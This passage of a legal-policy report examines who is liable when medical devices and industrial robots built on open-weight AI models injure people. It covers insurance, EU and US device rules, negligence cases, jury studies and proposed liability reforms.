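- Testudo covers lawsuits over generative AI, including bodily injury claims, but aims at medium and large companies that use AI and not specifically at device makers.

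Munich Re also sells medical product liability insurance to device developers, so they may not depend on the general policies that ISO's forms modify. Hogan Lovells' *Insuring AI risks* warns that traditional product liability policies may not adequately cover AI-based medical software, particularly if it keeps learning after sale, which a frozen open-weight model does not. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some UK insurers are adding express AI cover.

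The pump maker should get written confirmation that its policy covers injuries caused by the pump's AI model. An exclusion could leave a claim unpaid, and a maker with no other way to pay could also breach the Medical Device Regulation's rule on financial coverage, even before anyone is hurt.

### Promises to the hospital and from the factory

A hospital can ask the pump maker for an indemnity against claims caused by defects in the pump, including its AI model. The maker would normally exclude the hospital's own mistakes, such as ignoring an alarm. The indemnity moves risk towards the company that chose the model and designed the dose limits, but the hospital should check whether the maker's insurance covers it. If the policy excludes generative AI and the maker has little money, the indemnity could be worthless.

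In case B, the installer might instead ask the factory for an indemnity covering accidents that the factory causes, for example by switching off the scanner. This could matter a lot in the US, because many states enforce an employer's written promise to indemnify a supplier even when the worker can't sue the employer. The injured worker would still sue the installer, but the factory could end up paying.

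## When is the hospital or the clinician responsible?

In case A, a hospital that buys the pump and follows the instructions isn't responsible to device regulators for the pump's design. If the pump injures a patient, the patient generally has to show that the hospital or its staff were careless. The hospital takes on more responsibility if it uses the pump for something the maker never intended, and the most if it downloads an open model and builds its own dosing tool.

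### Using a device outside its intended purpose

Suppose a doctor connects a newborn to a pump that its maker sells only for adults. EU device law generally doesn't regulate how an individual professional uses a device, although national law may. But under MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), a hospital that changes the intended purpose of an approved device for its own use must follow the rules for devices made in-house. A hospital's written instruction to use adult pumps on newborns would probably count as such a change.

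In the US, federal device law doesn't limit a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for a condition other than the one it is marketed for. But that authority is no defence to a malpractice claim, and departing from the instructions gives the patient's lawyer an obvious first argument.

### Building a tool in-house in the EU

Article 5(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, lets hospitals and similar institutions make devices for their own patients without most of a manufacturer's duties. The hospital has to meet all of these conditions:

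- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity.
- It makes and uses the device under an appropriate quality management system.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, or performs well enough.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any general safety requirement the device doesn't fully meet.
- It documents the design, manufacture and performance in enough detail for the authority to check them, makes the device accordingly, and answers the authority's questions.
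- It reviews experience with the device and corrects faults.

The exemption doesn't cover industrial-scale manufacture, and member states can restrict particular types of in-house device. The general safety requirements still apply, so a pump built in-house must dose as accurately as a commercial one, but no notified body examines it before the hospital uses it on patients.

The hardest condition to meet for a dosing pump may be showing that no equivalent device is available, because hospitals can already buy many pumps. MDCG gives the example of a hospital that needs a device for children when the approved ones are only for adults. Saving money is not a good enough reason. The hospital must also keep checking the market. If the company in case A won approval for its pump, a hospital that had made an equivalent one would have to start switching to the approved pump.

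A hospital can make an in-house device from parts or from another type of product, so it can make one from a downloaded model, and it may not need to write any code. MDCG explains that a product sold only for research falls under Article 5(5) once a hospital gives it a medical purpose. By the same reasoning, a hospital that tells its nurses to ask a general-purpose model for morphine doses has probably made an in-house device, though a single doctor who asks the model a question probably hasn't.

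### When the hospital becomes a full manufacturer

If the hospital doesn't meet every condition, it needs the same approval as a company. It could fail a condition by letting patients use the tool at home, since MDCG excludes apps that patients can use outside the institution, or by giving the tool to a neighbouring hospital, even for free. Several hospitals may belong to the same legal entity, though even a single hospital building can house more than one legal entity.

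The regulation doesn't define "industrial scale". MDCG suggests looking at the volume, the manufacturing process and any commercial aspects, and expects a hospital to make no more devices than it needs. Volume is a poor guide for software because extra copies cost nothing to make.

Hospitals can share a written procedure for building a device, because MDCG doesn't count the procedure as a device. Fine-tuned weights would be much harder to describe as a written procedure, so a hospital that posts its dosing model online for others may be transferring a device.

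The European Commission's proposed reform would allow hospitals to transfer in-house devices to each other in some cases. According to the Association for Laboratory Medicine's comparison of the old and new wording, both hospitals would have to keep a transferred diagnostic test traceable, and the receiving hospital would report incidents to the hospital that made it. A similar rule for dosing tools would create a channel for reporting faults, which an ordinary model download lacks. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents biomedical societies, supports easier sharing and explicitly includes software.

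The UK is stricter. Its exemption covers diagnostic tests but not general medical devices or software, according to guidance from the regulator, the MHRA (*General information on the Health Institution Exemption*).

### In-house tools in the US

US law has no close equivalent of Article 5(5), but it exempts licensed practitioners from registering with FDA if they make devices solely for use in their own practice. FDA's guidance on medical software similarly does not treat doctors as manufacturers if they write an app for their own patients or share it within a group practice, unless they promote it for general use by other practitioners. It is less clear whether a tool that a large hospital uses on every ward counts as part of someone's practice.

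The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also excludes some software from the definition of a device. To be excluded, the software must support a health professional's decision, let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, and not analyse medical images or signals. A hospital could build a tool on an open model without the FDA's permission if the tool suggests a diagnosis and shows the evidence for it. The exclusion doesn't cover software that runs a pump.

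In March 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated laboratories' in-house tests as medical devices. The court considered these tests professional services. Hospitals may make the same argument about software they write themselves, though it would be hard to defend for a machine that delivers morphine intravenously.

If FDA doesn't review a tool, the hospital may be the only organisation that checks it before use. Gerke (2025), in *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, makes this point about AI that drafts clinical notes. FDA doesn't regulate the current versions as devices, so others have to make sure they are safe and effective.

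### What the patient has to prove

A doctor or nurse is negligent if their care falls below what a competent professional would have provided in the same situation. Courts usually rely on expert witnesses from the same field to establish that standard. A nurse who approves ten times the normal dose of morphine has probably fallen below it, even if the pump recommended that dose. If the dose is only 20% too high, experts may disagree about whether the nurse met the standard.

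A hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees. In the US, many doctors are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. Nurses are usually employees, so it is easier to hold the hospital liable in case A.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that hospitals must maintain safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee patient care and enforce adequate policies. Applied to the pump, these duties cover several decisions:

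- **Choosing.** The hospital should ask what evidence supports the pump and whether its own patients resemble those in the tests.
- **Testing.** It should try the pump with its own records and drug library before connecting patients.
- **Training.** Nurses need to know what the model can get wrong and how to stop it.
- **Monitoring.** The hospital should look for unusual doses and act on safety notices.

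From August 2028, unless the law changes first, a hospital's breach of its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act could also be evidence of carelessness.

In Europe, claims against hospitals and clinicians depend on national law. German law presumes an error when a patient is injured by a risk that the hospital could fully control, and courts have applied this rule to faulty equipment. The hospital can rebut the presumption, and it would have a better argument if the fault were in a model's weights than if it were a worn cable, because a fault in the weights is harder to detect.

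### What courts have done in software cases

Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 US court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. Some came from outside healthcare, and few concerned AI. The 51 decisions fall into three groups.

**Software that manages care or resources.** In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's confusing interface had made doctors think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the patients alleged that the hospital itself had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. A hospital that ignored an update for the pump in case A might face a similar claim.

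In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), a heart-screening program classified a young man as "normal" although his family had a history of congenital heart defects. His doctors relied on the result, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, where the argument would be that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer themselves. The ordinary negligence claim against the developer failed, partly because of its licence terms and because it wasn't a "healthcare provider" under state law. In other cases, courts have allowed negligence claims against software developers.

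*Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic* is very close to case A. Someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The claim was against the doctors, a technician and the clinic.

Patients often lost claims against developers because they could show that the software had made an error but not which design flaw had caused it. Mello and Guha expect AI to make the flaw harder to identify. They also found that patients have difficulty proving that a doctor should have distrusted an output, because a model can work well for most people but badly for a particular group.

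These obstacles may push patients towards suing the hospital, because it is easier to explain to a jury that nobody trained the nurse than why a model multiplied a dose by ten. The review can't show how often this happens, since most claims settle without a written decision. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a presentation by NSO, also notes that few negligent injuries of any kind become claims.

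Newer cases haven't settled much. In 2026, Hogan Lovells still found no clear framework for claims against AI developers and noted that the number of parties involved makes causation hard to establish. A lawsuit filed on 22 July 2026 tests a different theory. Doximity's *What Happens When Chatbots Give Medical Advice?* reports that the plaintiff, Scott Winters, accuses OpenAI of the "unauthorized practice of medicine" through ChatGPT. The outcome may matter less for hospitals, which have licensed staff between the model and the patient.

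### How jurors judge clinicians who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how Americans might decide cases about doctors' use of AI advice. Each of 2,000 adults in a representative sample read one of four stories, in which the AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every story. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection.

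Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked 1,334 adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Versions of the story differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and what the AI had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI found | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
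|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Overruling a correct AI hurt the radiologist's defense, and agreeing with a wrong one gave little protection. In the brain bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from 72.9% to 48.8% when they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

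These results suggest that a nurse has a legal reason to follow the pump's recommended dose. If the nurse overrides a correct dose and the patient is harmed, the pump's log will contain the correct dose. However, participants in both experiments read short summaries alone. Real jurors hear experts and deliberate together, and in most European countries a judge decides these claims without a jury.

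### Can a human check carry the responsibility?

Makers and hospitals often describe the clinician as the last check on an AI system. This is partly right, because a nurse can see that a patient is drowsy, knows the normal dose and can refuse an absurd one. The Cures Act relies on the same idea when it excludes software from the definition of a medical device if a professional can review its recommendations.

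Making clinicians responsible for checking a device's output relies on them to catch its mistakes, which people often fail to do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced readers chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

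Explaining an AI model's predictions may not stop clinicians from being misled by them. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 clinicians on written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Showing them which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop.

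Clinicians also ignore computer warnings when there are too many. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable, since the alerts were often irrelevant, but clinicians who get used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss an important one.

Time pressure weakens checking further. In 2023 ProPublica reported that over two months, doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims that a computer had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting, and these decisions were about payment, not treatment. Still, a doctor's signature on each decision was very weak evidence that anyone had thought about it.

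The pump could easily create similar conditions. Suppose a nurse looks after six patients and each pump proposes a new dose every ten minutes. The nurse must check 36 proposals an hour, which takes 18 minutes at 30 seconds each. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, the nurse will see one about every 23 twelve-hour shifts, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Few people would stay alert. The hospital can predict this before it buys the pumps, so a patient could argue that the hospital was negligent to rely on the nurse.

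Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But being aware of the bias doesn't give a nurse more time to check the output. Mello and Guha recommend that hospitals judge each tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely someone is to catch them, how much harm they could do, and how likely an injury is to lead to compensation. The chance of catching an error depends partly on how much time staff have and how much they can see of the tool's work.

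A human check usually adds someone to sue without releasing anyone else from liability, although such a check did help the developer in *Sampson*. The nurse therefore shouldn't be solely responsible unless the pump was sound and the hospital gave the nurse enough time, training and authority to use it safely.

Mello and Guha describe a buyer's market in which AI developers compete for hospitals' business, so a hospital that buys a pump may be able to negotiate an indemnity. If it instead downloads a model and builds its own tool, it has no seller to bargain with and may have to pay for the model's errors as well as its own.

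### When the device acts by itself

If the pump changes the dose without anyone's approval, a nurse can't be negligent for approving the change. The staff's responsibility then depends on whether the patient was suitable for automatic dosing, and whether they set the right limits and responded to alarms. The hospital's choice and monitoring of the pump matter more, as does the maker's design. A patient might find the case simpler, because nobody can blame the overdose on a human decision made seconds earlier.

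In a pilot in Utah, an AI system from Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Utah and Doctronic argue that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, the software would be a medical device under FDA guidance.

Care delivered with AI could count as medical practice even if the AI is regulated as a device, just as a surgeon practises medicine with a scalpel, which is a device. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, takes this approach. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explains that the bill would permit AI to prescribe medicines without human sign-off. The bill would also require the state's permission and FDA authorisation of the AI as a device. It doesn't settle who would pay for a wrong prescription.

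### Is running an open model practising medicine?

Adrian Gropper, a physician involved in the open-source assistant MAIA, argues that a doctor who runs a published open-weight assistant is practising medicine, not operating a device. MAIA answers doctors' and patients' questions about the patient's medical records. The project's essay *The Patient Control Imperative* calls MAIA a "published methodology" and argues that independent experts can verify how the model reasons because its weights are open. On this view, a doctor who adopts the method is relying on peer-reviewed literature, as with any other technique, and doesn't need FDA clearance. The essay adds that the Cures Act prohibits FDA from regulating medical decision support.

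Part of this argument is sound. Publishing a method is different from selling a product, and MDCG agrees that a shared written procedure is not a device. FDA's exemption for practitioners also partly protects a doctor who builds a tool solely for their own patients. If the doctor uses the model to find old test results and then reads the results themselves, a device review would seem to add little.

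The essay overstates the Cures Act. The exclusion covers only software that meets all of its conditions, which concern support for health professionals, not patients. When a patient asks MAIA what to do about chest pain, no professional reviews the answer. A tool that analyses scans or controls a pump also falls outside the exclusion.

Open weights also help experts less than the essay claims, because experts can test the model but can't read its reasoning from the weights. Peer review of a method doesn't check the copy a doctor runs. The distinction between a method and a device no longer holds once someone installs the software and uses it on patients. In the EU, a clinic that did so for a medical purpose would need to meet the conditions of Article 5(5) or use an approved product.

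If running the model is simply practising medicine, a wrong answer is the doctor's own mistake, and the doctor can't point to a regulator's approval or a manufacturer's instructions. The volunteers who published the assistant may be exempt from product liability in the EU and hard to sue in the US. An injured patient might then be able to claim only from the doctor and the doctor's malpractice insurer.

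## Who should bear the cost, and what reforms are proposed?

Under current law, the pump maker in case A usually pays for an overdose, even if the error was already in the model it downloaded. Some politicians and scholars want the model developer to share that cost. Others want the hospital to pay more of it. A compensation fund could also pay the patient regardless of who was at fault.

### The case for making the integrator pay

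The argument for leaving the cost with the integrator is that it chose to use a general model for a dangerous job, it can test the finished device and add protection such as a dose ceiling, and it earns money from each sale, so it can build the cost of accidents into the price. American courts reason similarly when they protect component suppliers. Gomes, who opposes tight restrictions on open models, also treats the product liability of companies that deploy modified models as the legal remedy when fine-tuning removes safety training.

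The premise about choice is hard to dispute. The premise about testing is only partly true, because a maker may never find a rare error, and a dose ceiling won't stop a dose that is 50% too high. The premise about price fails when a small company goes bankrupt after its first serious accident.

### Why the developer might have to share the cost

Only the developer knows how it trained the model, and one fault in the weights can affect every device built on them. A commercial developer may also be far richer than the companies that use its model.

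Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, compares AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). The Republican senator Josh Hawley made a similar argument at a hearing on 30 September 2026, where the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

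Both debates followed incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The companies that built those agents were running them and could have stopped them. The argument from control doesn't apply to an open-weight developer, which can't stop a pump or even monitor it. The argument from knowledge still applies, though a developer can know how a model was trained without knowing that it makes mistakes about morphine. Liability would give the developer a reason to check for such mistakes.

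### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take precautions, which keeps the total cost of accidents and prevention as low as possible.

Suppose an open model makes an error in morphine doses. If nobody prevents it, the overdoses will cost €400,000 for each device maker that uses the model. A maker can find and block the error in its own device for €100,000. The developer can remove it before release for €1 million, by screening its medical training data and testing the model on drug calculations.

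| Device makers using the model | Harm if nobody acts | Cost if every maker acts | Cost if the developer acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €400,000 | €100,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 10 | €4,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| 50 | €20,000,000 | €5,000,000 | €1,000,000 |

With one device maker, the developer's work would cost €1 million and prevent only €400,000 of harm. With fifty, the developer could prevent the harm for the same €1 million, while the makers would spend €5 million between them. If only the makers are liable, patients are still protected, because each maker would spend €100,000 to prevent €400,000 of harm, but the total cost is €4 million higher than necessary. The makers would do better to pay the developer €20,000 each, but they would have to find one another first, and each would gain by letting the others pay.

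The answer depends on how well the developer's checks work. If they prevented only 80% of the overdoses, the remaining harm would be €4 million, and the developer's advantage would disappear. A dose ceiling also stops errors from a faulty sensor or a mix-up of units, which no developer can prevent. The example therefore supports making the developer share liability for faults in widely used weights, but it is a poor reason to release the pump maker from liability for a pump without a ceiling.

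When a developer decides how much to test a model, it also doesn't yet know whether one device maker or fifty will use it. Download figures for its earlier models would give it a rough idea.

### Would liability end open release?

A developer that gives its model away might earn nothing from the fifty makers and still face claims for €20 million, so it could keep its next model on its own servers. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the specialised chips that AI needs. For organisations elsewhere, a downloaded model may be the only one they can run themselves. Gomes also expects restrictions to push users towards unsupervised, informal channels. That argument concerns limits on access, but liability heavy enough to stop publication would have a similar effect. In medical devices it could even reduce safety for a while, because makers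 would keep their old copies and nobody would publish corrected ones.

Many tort scholars favour strict liability for companies that distribute AI, because injured people will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside a model. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, an article summarised on The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that these scholars ignore how much wider liability would raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

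The counterargument is that if the developer is exempt and the pump maker is insolvent, the patient bears the cost. This is a particular concern with small integrators, which are the most likely to build on free models and the least likely to be able to pay. In the earlier €1 million example, the pump maker's insolvency left the patient with only €50,000.

The objection is strong when a university group releases the weights, but much weaker when a company releases them to sell chips or cloud services, because the company profits from the release and can insure against claims. The commercial-supply test in the EU's product liability directive is already meant to distinguish these cases.

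Liability for negligence is a possible compromise. Ramakrishnan's article on tort law and frontier AI defends it, with qualifications, as the main basis for judging how companies develop and release these models. Under this rule, a developer that had tested its model properly would owe nothing for an error it missed. But the patient would have to prove that the developer was careless, mostly from records the developer holds.

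### Hospitals, insurance and compensation funds

A law could instead make the deploying institution pay first. The hospital decides to use the pump, benefits from it, is easy for the patient to identify, and is less likely to disappear than a start-up. In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, according to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's official history of the proposal.

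The main objection to holding the hospital strictly liable is that it has little power to fix the model. Strict liability would still give it a reason to buy only from makers that could show good test results and adequate insurance. A large hospital group could probably insist on both, but a small clinic would have to accept the seller's terms. A public hospital would have to pay damages from the budget for other patients' care.

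Compulsory insurance can compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, without changing who is liable. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to have sufficient financial coverage. Legislators could set a minimum sum and extend the duty to companies that install factory robots. Insurers could also charge less for safer designs, such as a pump with a dose ceiling. However, some insurers now exclude generative AI from their general policies, so a duty to insure could keep small manufacturers off the market if nobody will cover them.

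A no-fault fund would pay the patient without anyone having to prove where the error arose. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If each of the fifty makers sold 2,000 pumps, a levy of €200 per pump would raise €20 million, enough to cover all the harm in the example.

A flat levy charges careless and careful makers the same amount. The fund could instead charge more for riskier products and recover money from negligent companies. It would then need investigators who could examine models, which would also help regulators. A levy on free downloads seems harder to collect, so device makers would probably finance the fund. EU law lets member states set up schemes for people who can't recover their losses, and a fund limited to those patients would cost much less than one covering every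 injury.

### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over reviving it

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, alongside the strict liability rules for products.

The proposal would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing harm, provided the injured person first made the claim plausible. If the defendant refused to comply, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did if the injured person showed that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system's output, and that the output had caused the harm. The defendant could have rebutted either presumption.

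In case A, suppose the hospital never trained its nurses on the pump. The patient would have had to show that this breached a duty meant to prevent such injuries and that it probably affected the dose, but not exactly how it did so. A patient who sued only the hospital could also have sought records from the pump maker, which the product liability directive doesn't allow.

The disclosure power applied to providers and users of high-risk systems, so it probably wouldn't have covered a developer that had published only a model. A 2024 study for the Parliament recommended extending the directive to general-purpose AI and eventually replacing it with a regulation on software liability. That extension would have mattered more to the patient in case A than the original text would have.

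The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American opposition may have influenced the decision but points out that the proposal was already in trouble. Parliament was divided. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led its work on the directive, wanted to harmonise 27 national liability laws, while the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

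The withdrawal of the EU's AI liability proposal became official in October 2025. That December, the European Parliament's legal affairs committee voted overwhelmingly against challenging it in court. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, concluded that the vote probably ended the proposal for good.

Parliament returned to the argument on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI governance. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Commissioner Jozef Síkela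 blamed the withdrawal on reluctance among national governments and said that the AI Act and the new product liability rules cover some of what the directive would have covered.

Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, has the stronger argument on compensation. He told Tech Policy Press that fines can punish a company without paying its victims anything. But the product liability directive does let victims claim compensation, and it already provides for disclosure of evidence and presumptions that help an injured patient sue the pump maker. A revived AI Liability Directive would add most to claims against hospitals and against developers protected by the open-source exemption.

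Parliament can't revive the directive by itself, because the Commission has to propose it. National governments would then have to agree to something similar to what they resisted.

### What the AI LEAD Act would do

The *AI LEAD Act*, which Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developers in federal court. It covers software and "data systems" that use machine learning to make predictions, recommendations or decisions, including those built into hardware. Open-weight models probably qualify, and the bill's liability rules contain no open-source exemption. Both companies in case A would probably count as developers, since the term includes anyone who designs, produces or substantially modifies an AI system.

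A patient could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict, meaning the patient wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and it would apply even without a contract between the patient and the developer. The definition of design includes the choice of training data and any unexpected behaviour that emerges in the product.

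A developer would escape strict liability for harm "solely caused" by a substantial modification. A substantial modification is a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the product's purpose or function and that the developer neither authorised nor could reasonably have anticipated. A company that releases weights for others to fine-tune can reasonably anticipate fine-tuning, although it might not have anticipated the model's use in a morphine pump. If the dosing error was already present in the released model, the modification was not the sole cause of the harm, so the exception would not apply.

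As a deployer, the hospital would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the pump or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the claim against the hospital if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital could be liable in its place and then try to recover the money. This would protect a patient whose pump maker had gone bankrupt, but it would make it risky for hospitals to buy from small manufacturers.

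Other parts of the bill would also affect open models:

- Developers could not use contracts to waive deployers' rights or unreasonably limit liability. The "as is" clauses in open-model licences might therefore be partly unenforceable.
- A foreign developer would have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits before making its product available there. A laboratory abroad that simply posts a file might ignore this.
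- The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. Developers could face claims over models they released years before.

The bill would create a federal claim, so it might also help patients when FDA premarket approval blocks their state-law claims. Courts would have to decide whether Congress meant to allow the federal claim for FDA-approved devices.

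Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and *AI LEAD Act*, a tracker on the campaign site Modern Action, lists no scheduled vote. Two more senators signed on in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

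Several newer American proposals are less relevant to devices. A bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It wouldn't cover an overdose. A Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft's effect on case A would depend on whether it also displaced ordinary state injury law.

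### The American Law Institute and the UK review

The American Law Institute began its project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. It is writing "principles" rather than a restatement of existing law because there aren't yet enough AI cases to restate. The project covers only physical injury and property damage, so both the pump and the robot arm fall within it. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the project with Ramakrishnan, has said the hard questions include the division of responsibility along the supply chain and the use of open-source code in foundation models.

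The American Law Institute's advisers on its AI liability project include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a retired Medtronic lawyer, judges, and the law professor Bryan Choi, who argues against immunity for open-source AI (American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). Only members and project participants can read the drafts. The American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists the project as ongoing, and members did not vote on a draft of it in May. A finished text wouldn't bind courts, but judges with few precedents might well adopt its position on component suppliers.

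The UK is also reconsidering its product liability law, which dates from 1987. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, opened a consultation that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products, including when people download them, and clarifying who is liable after a substantial modification. Under the proposals, courts could presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally hard to get. The commission's list of key proposals has no open-source exemption, although the existing defences would remain. The commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any new law is probably years away.

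### Narrower reforms

Legislators could also reduce the number of injuries without first settling who should pay for them.

A law could require developers to provide basic documentation for any open model that controls treatment or dangerous machinery. This might include the exact version, the main sources of its medical or robotics data, relevant test results, known faults and a contact for reporting new ones. The developer would write it once, so that each device maker wouldn't have to investigate the same model separately.

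A duty on every developer to document its models would apply even to volunteers who never intended theirs for devices. A simpler rule would require integrators to use only documented models in the riskiest devices. A developer that wanted its model in pumps would publish the information, and other developers could ignore the rule. Documentation can't reveal an error that nobody has found, so the pump would still need its dose limit.

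A regulator could keep a register of the model version in each device. A digital fingerprint identifies a file exactly, but it changes completely if even one weight changes, so fine-tuned copies of the same model would look unrelated. The register would therefore need to record the original model as well as the final version.

Manufacturers might object that a public register would let competitors see how they built their products. It could also help attackers, who can download an open model and search it for weaknesses. Regulators could keep the model's identity confidential and still trace a fault. This would be easier for medical devices, which already have official databases, than for robot installations, which often have no central record.

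**Shared fault notices.** A register would let a regulator warn every affected manufacturer after the first accident. Suppose the pumps from each of the fifty makers cause one overdose every fifty weeks, or about one a week in total. If each maker acts only after its own first overdose, fifty patients are hurt before every maker has acted. If the regulator sends a warning after the first overdose and all the makers lower their dose limits within two weeks, about three patients are hurt.

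Companies may hesitate to report a fault that could be used against them in court. Under FDA rules, an incident report is not an admission that the device caused the harm, and a shared notice could have the same protection. The notice should also go to the model developer, who may be the only one able to correct the weights. A shared notice seems the most useful of the narrower reforms for the effort it takes, since it needs no agreement about liability and works even if the developer has stopped maintaining the model.

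Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials in 1998, and it could offer open-model developers similar protection. A developer would be protected from strict liability if it documented its model, tested it for specified hazards and passed on fault reports. It would remain liable for negligence and for hiding a known fault.

This protection would reward developers for helping device makers, whereas current US law gives them some reason not to. The conditions would be hard to set. If they are too easy, a developer can get immunity by completing a few pages of paperwork, and if they are too strict, only large companies will qualify. The protection would also remove a defendant that could have paid the patient, so it would be fair only if the integrator had to carry enough insurance or a fund covered the shortfall.
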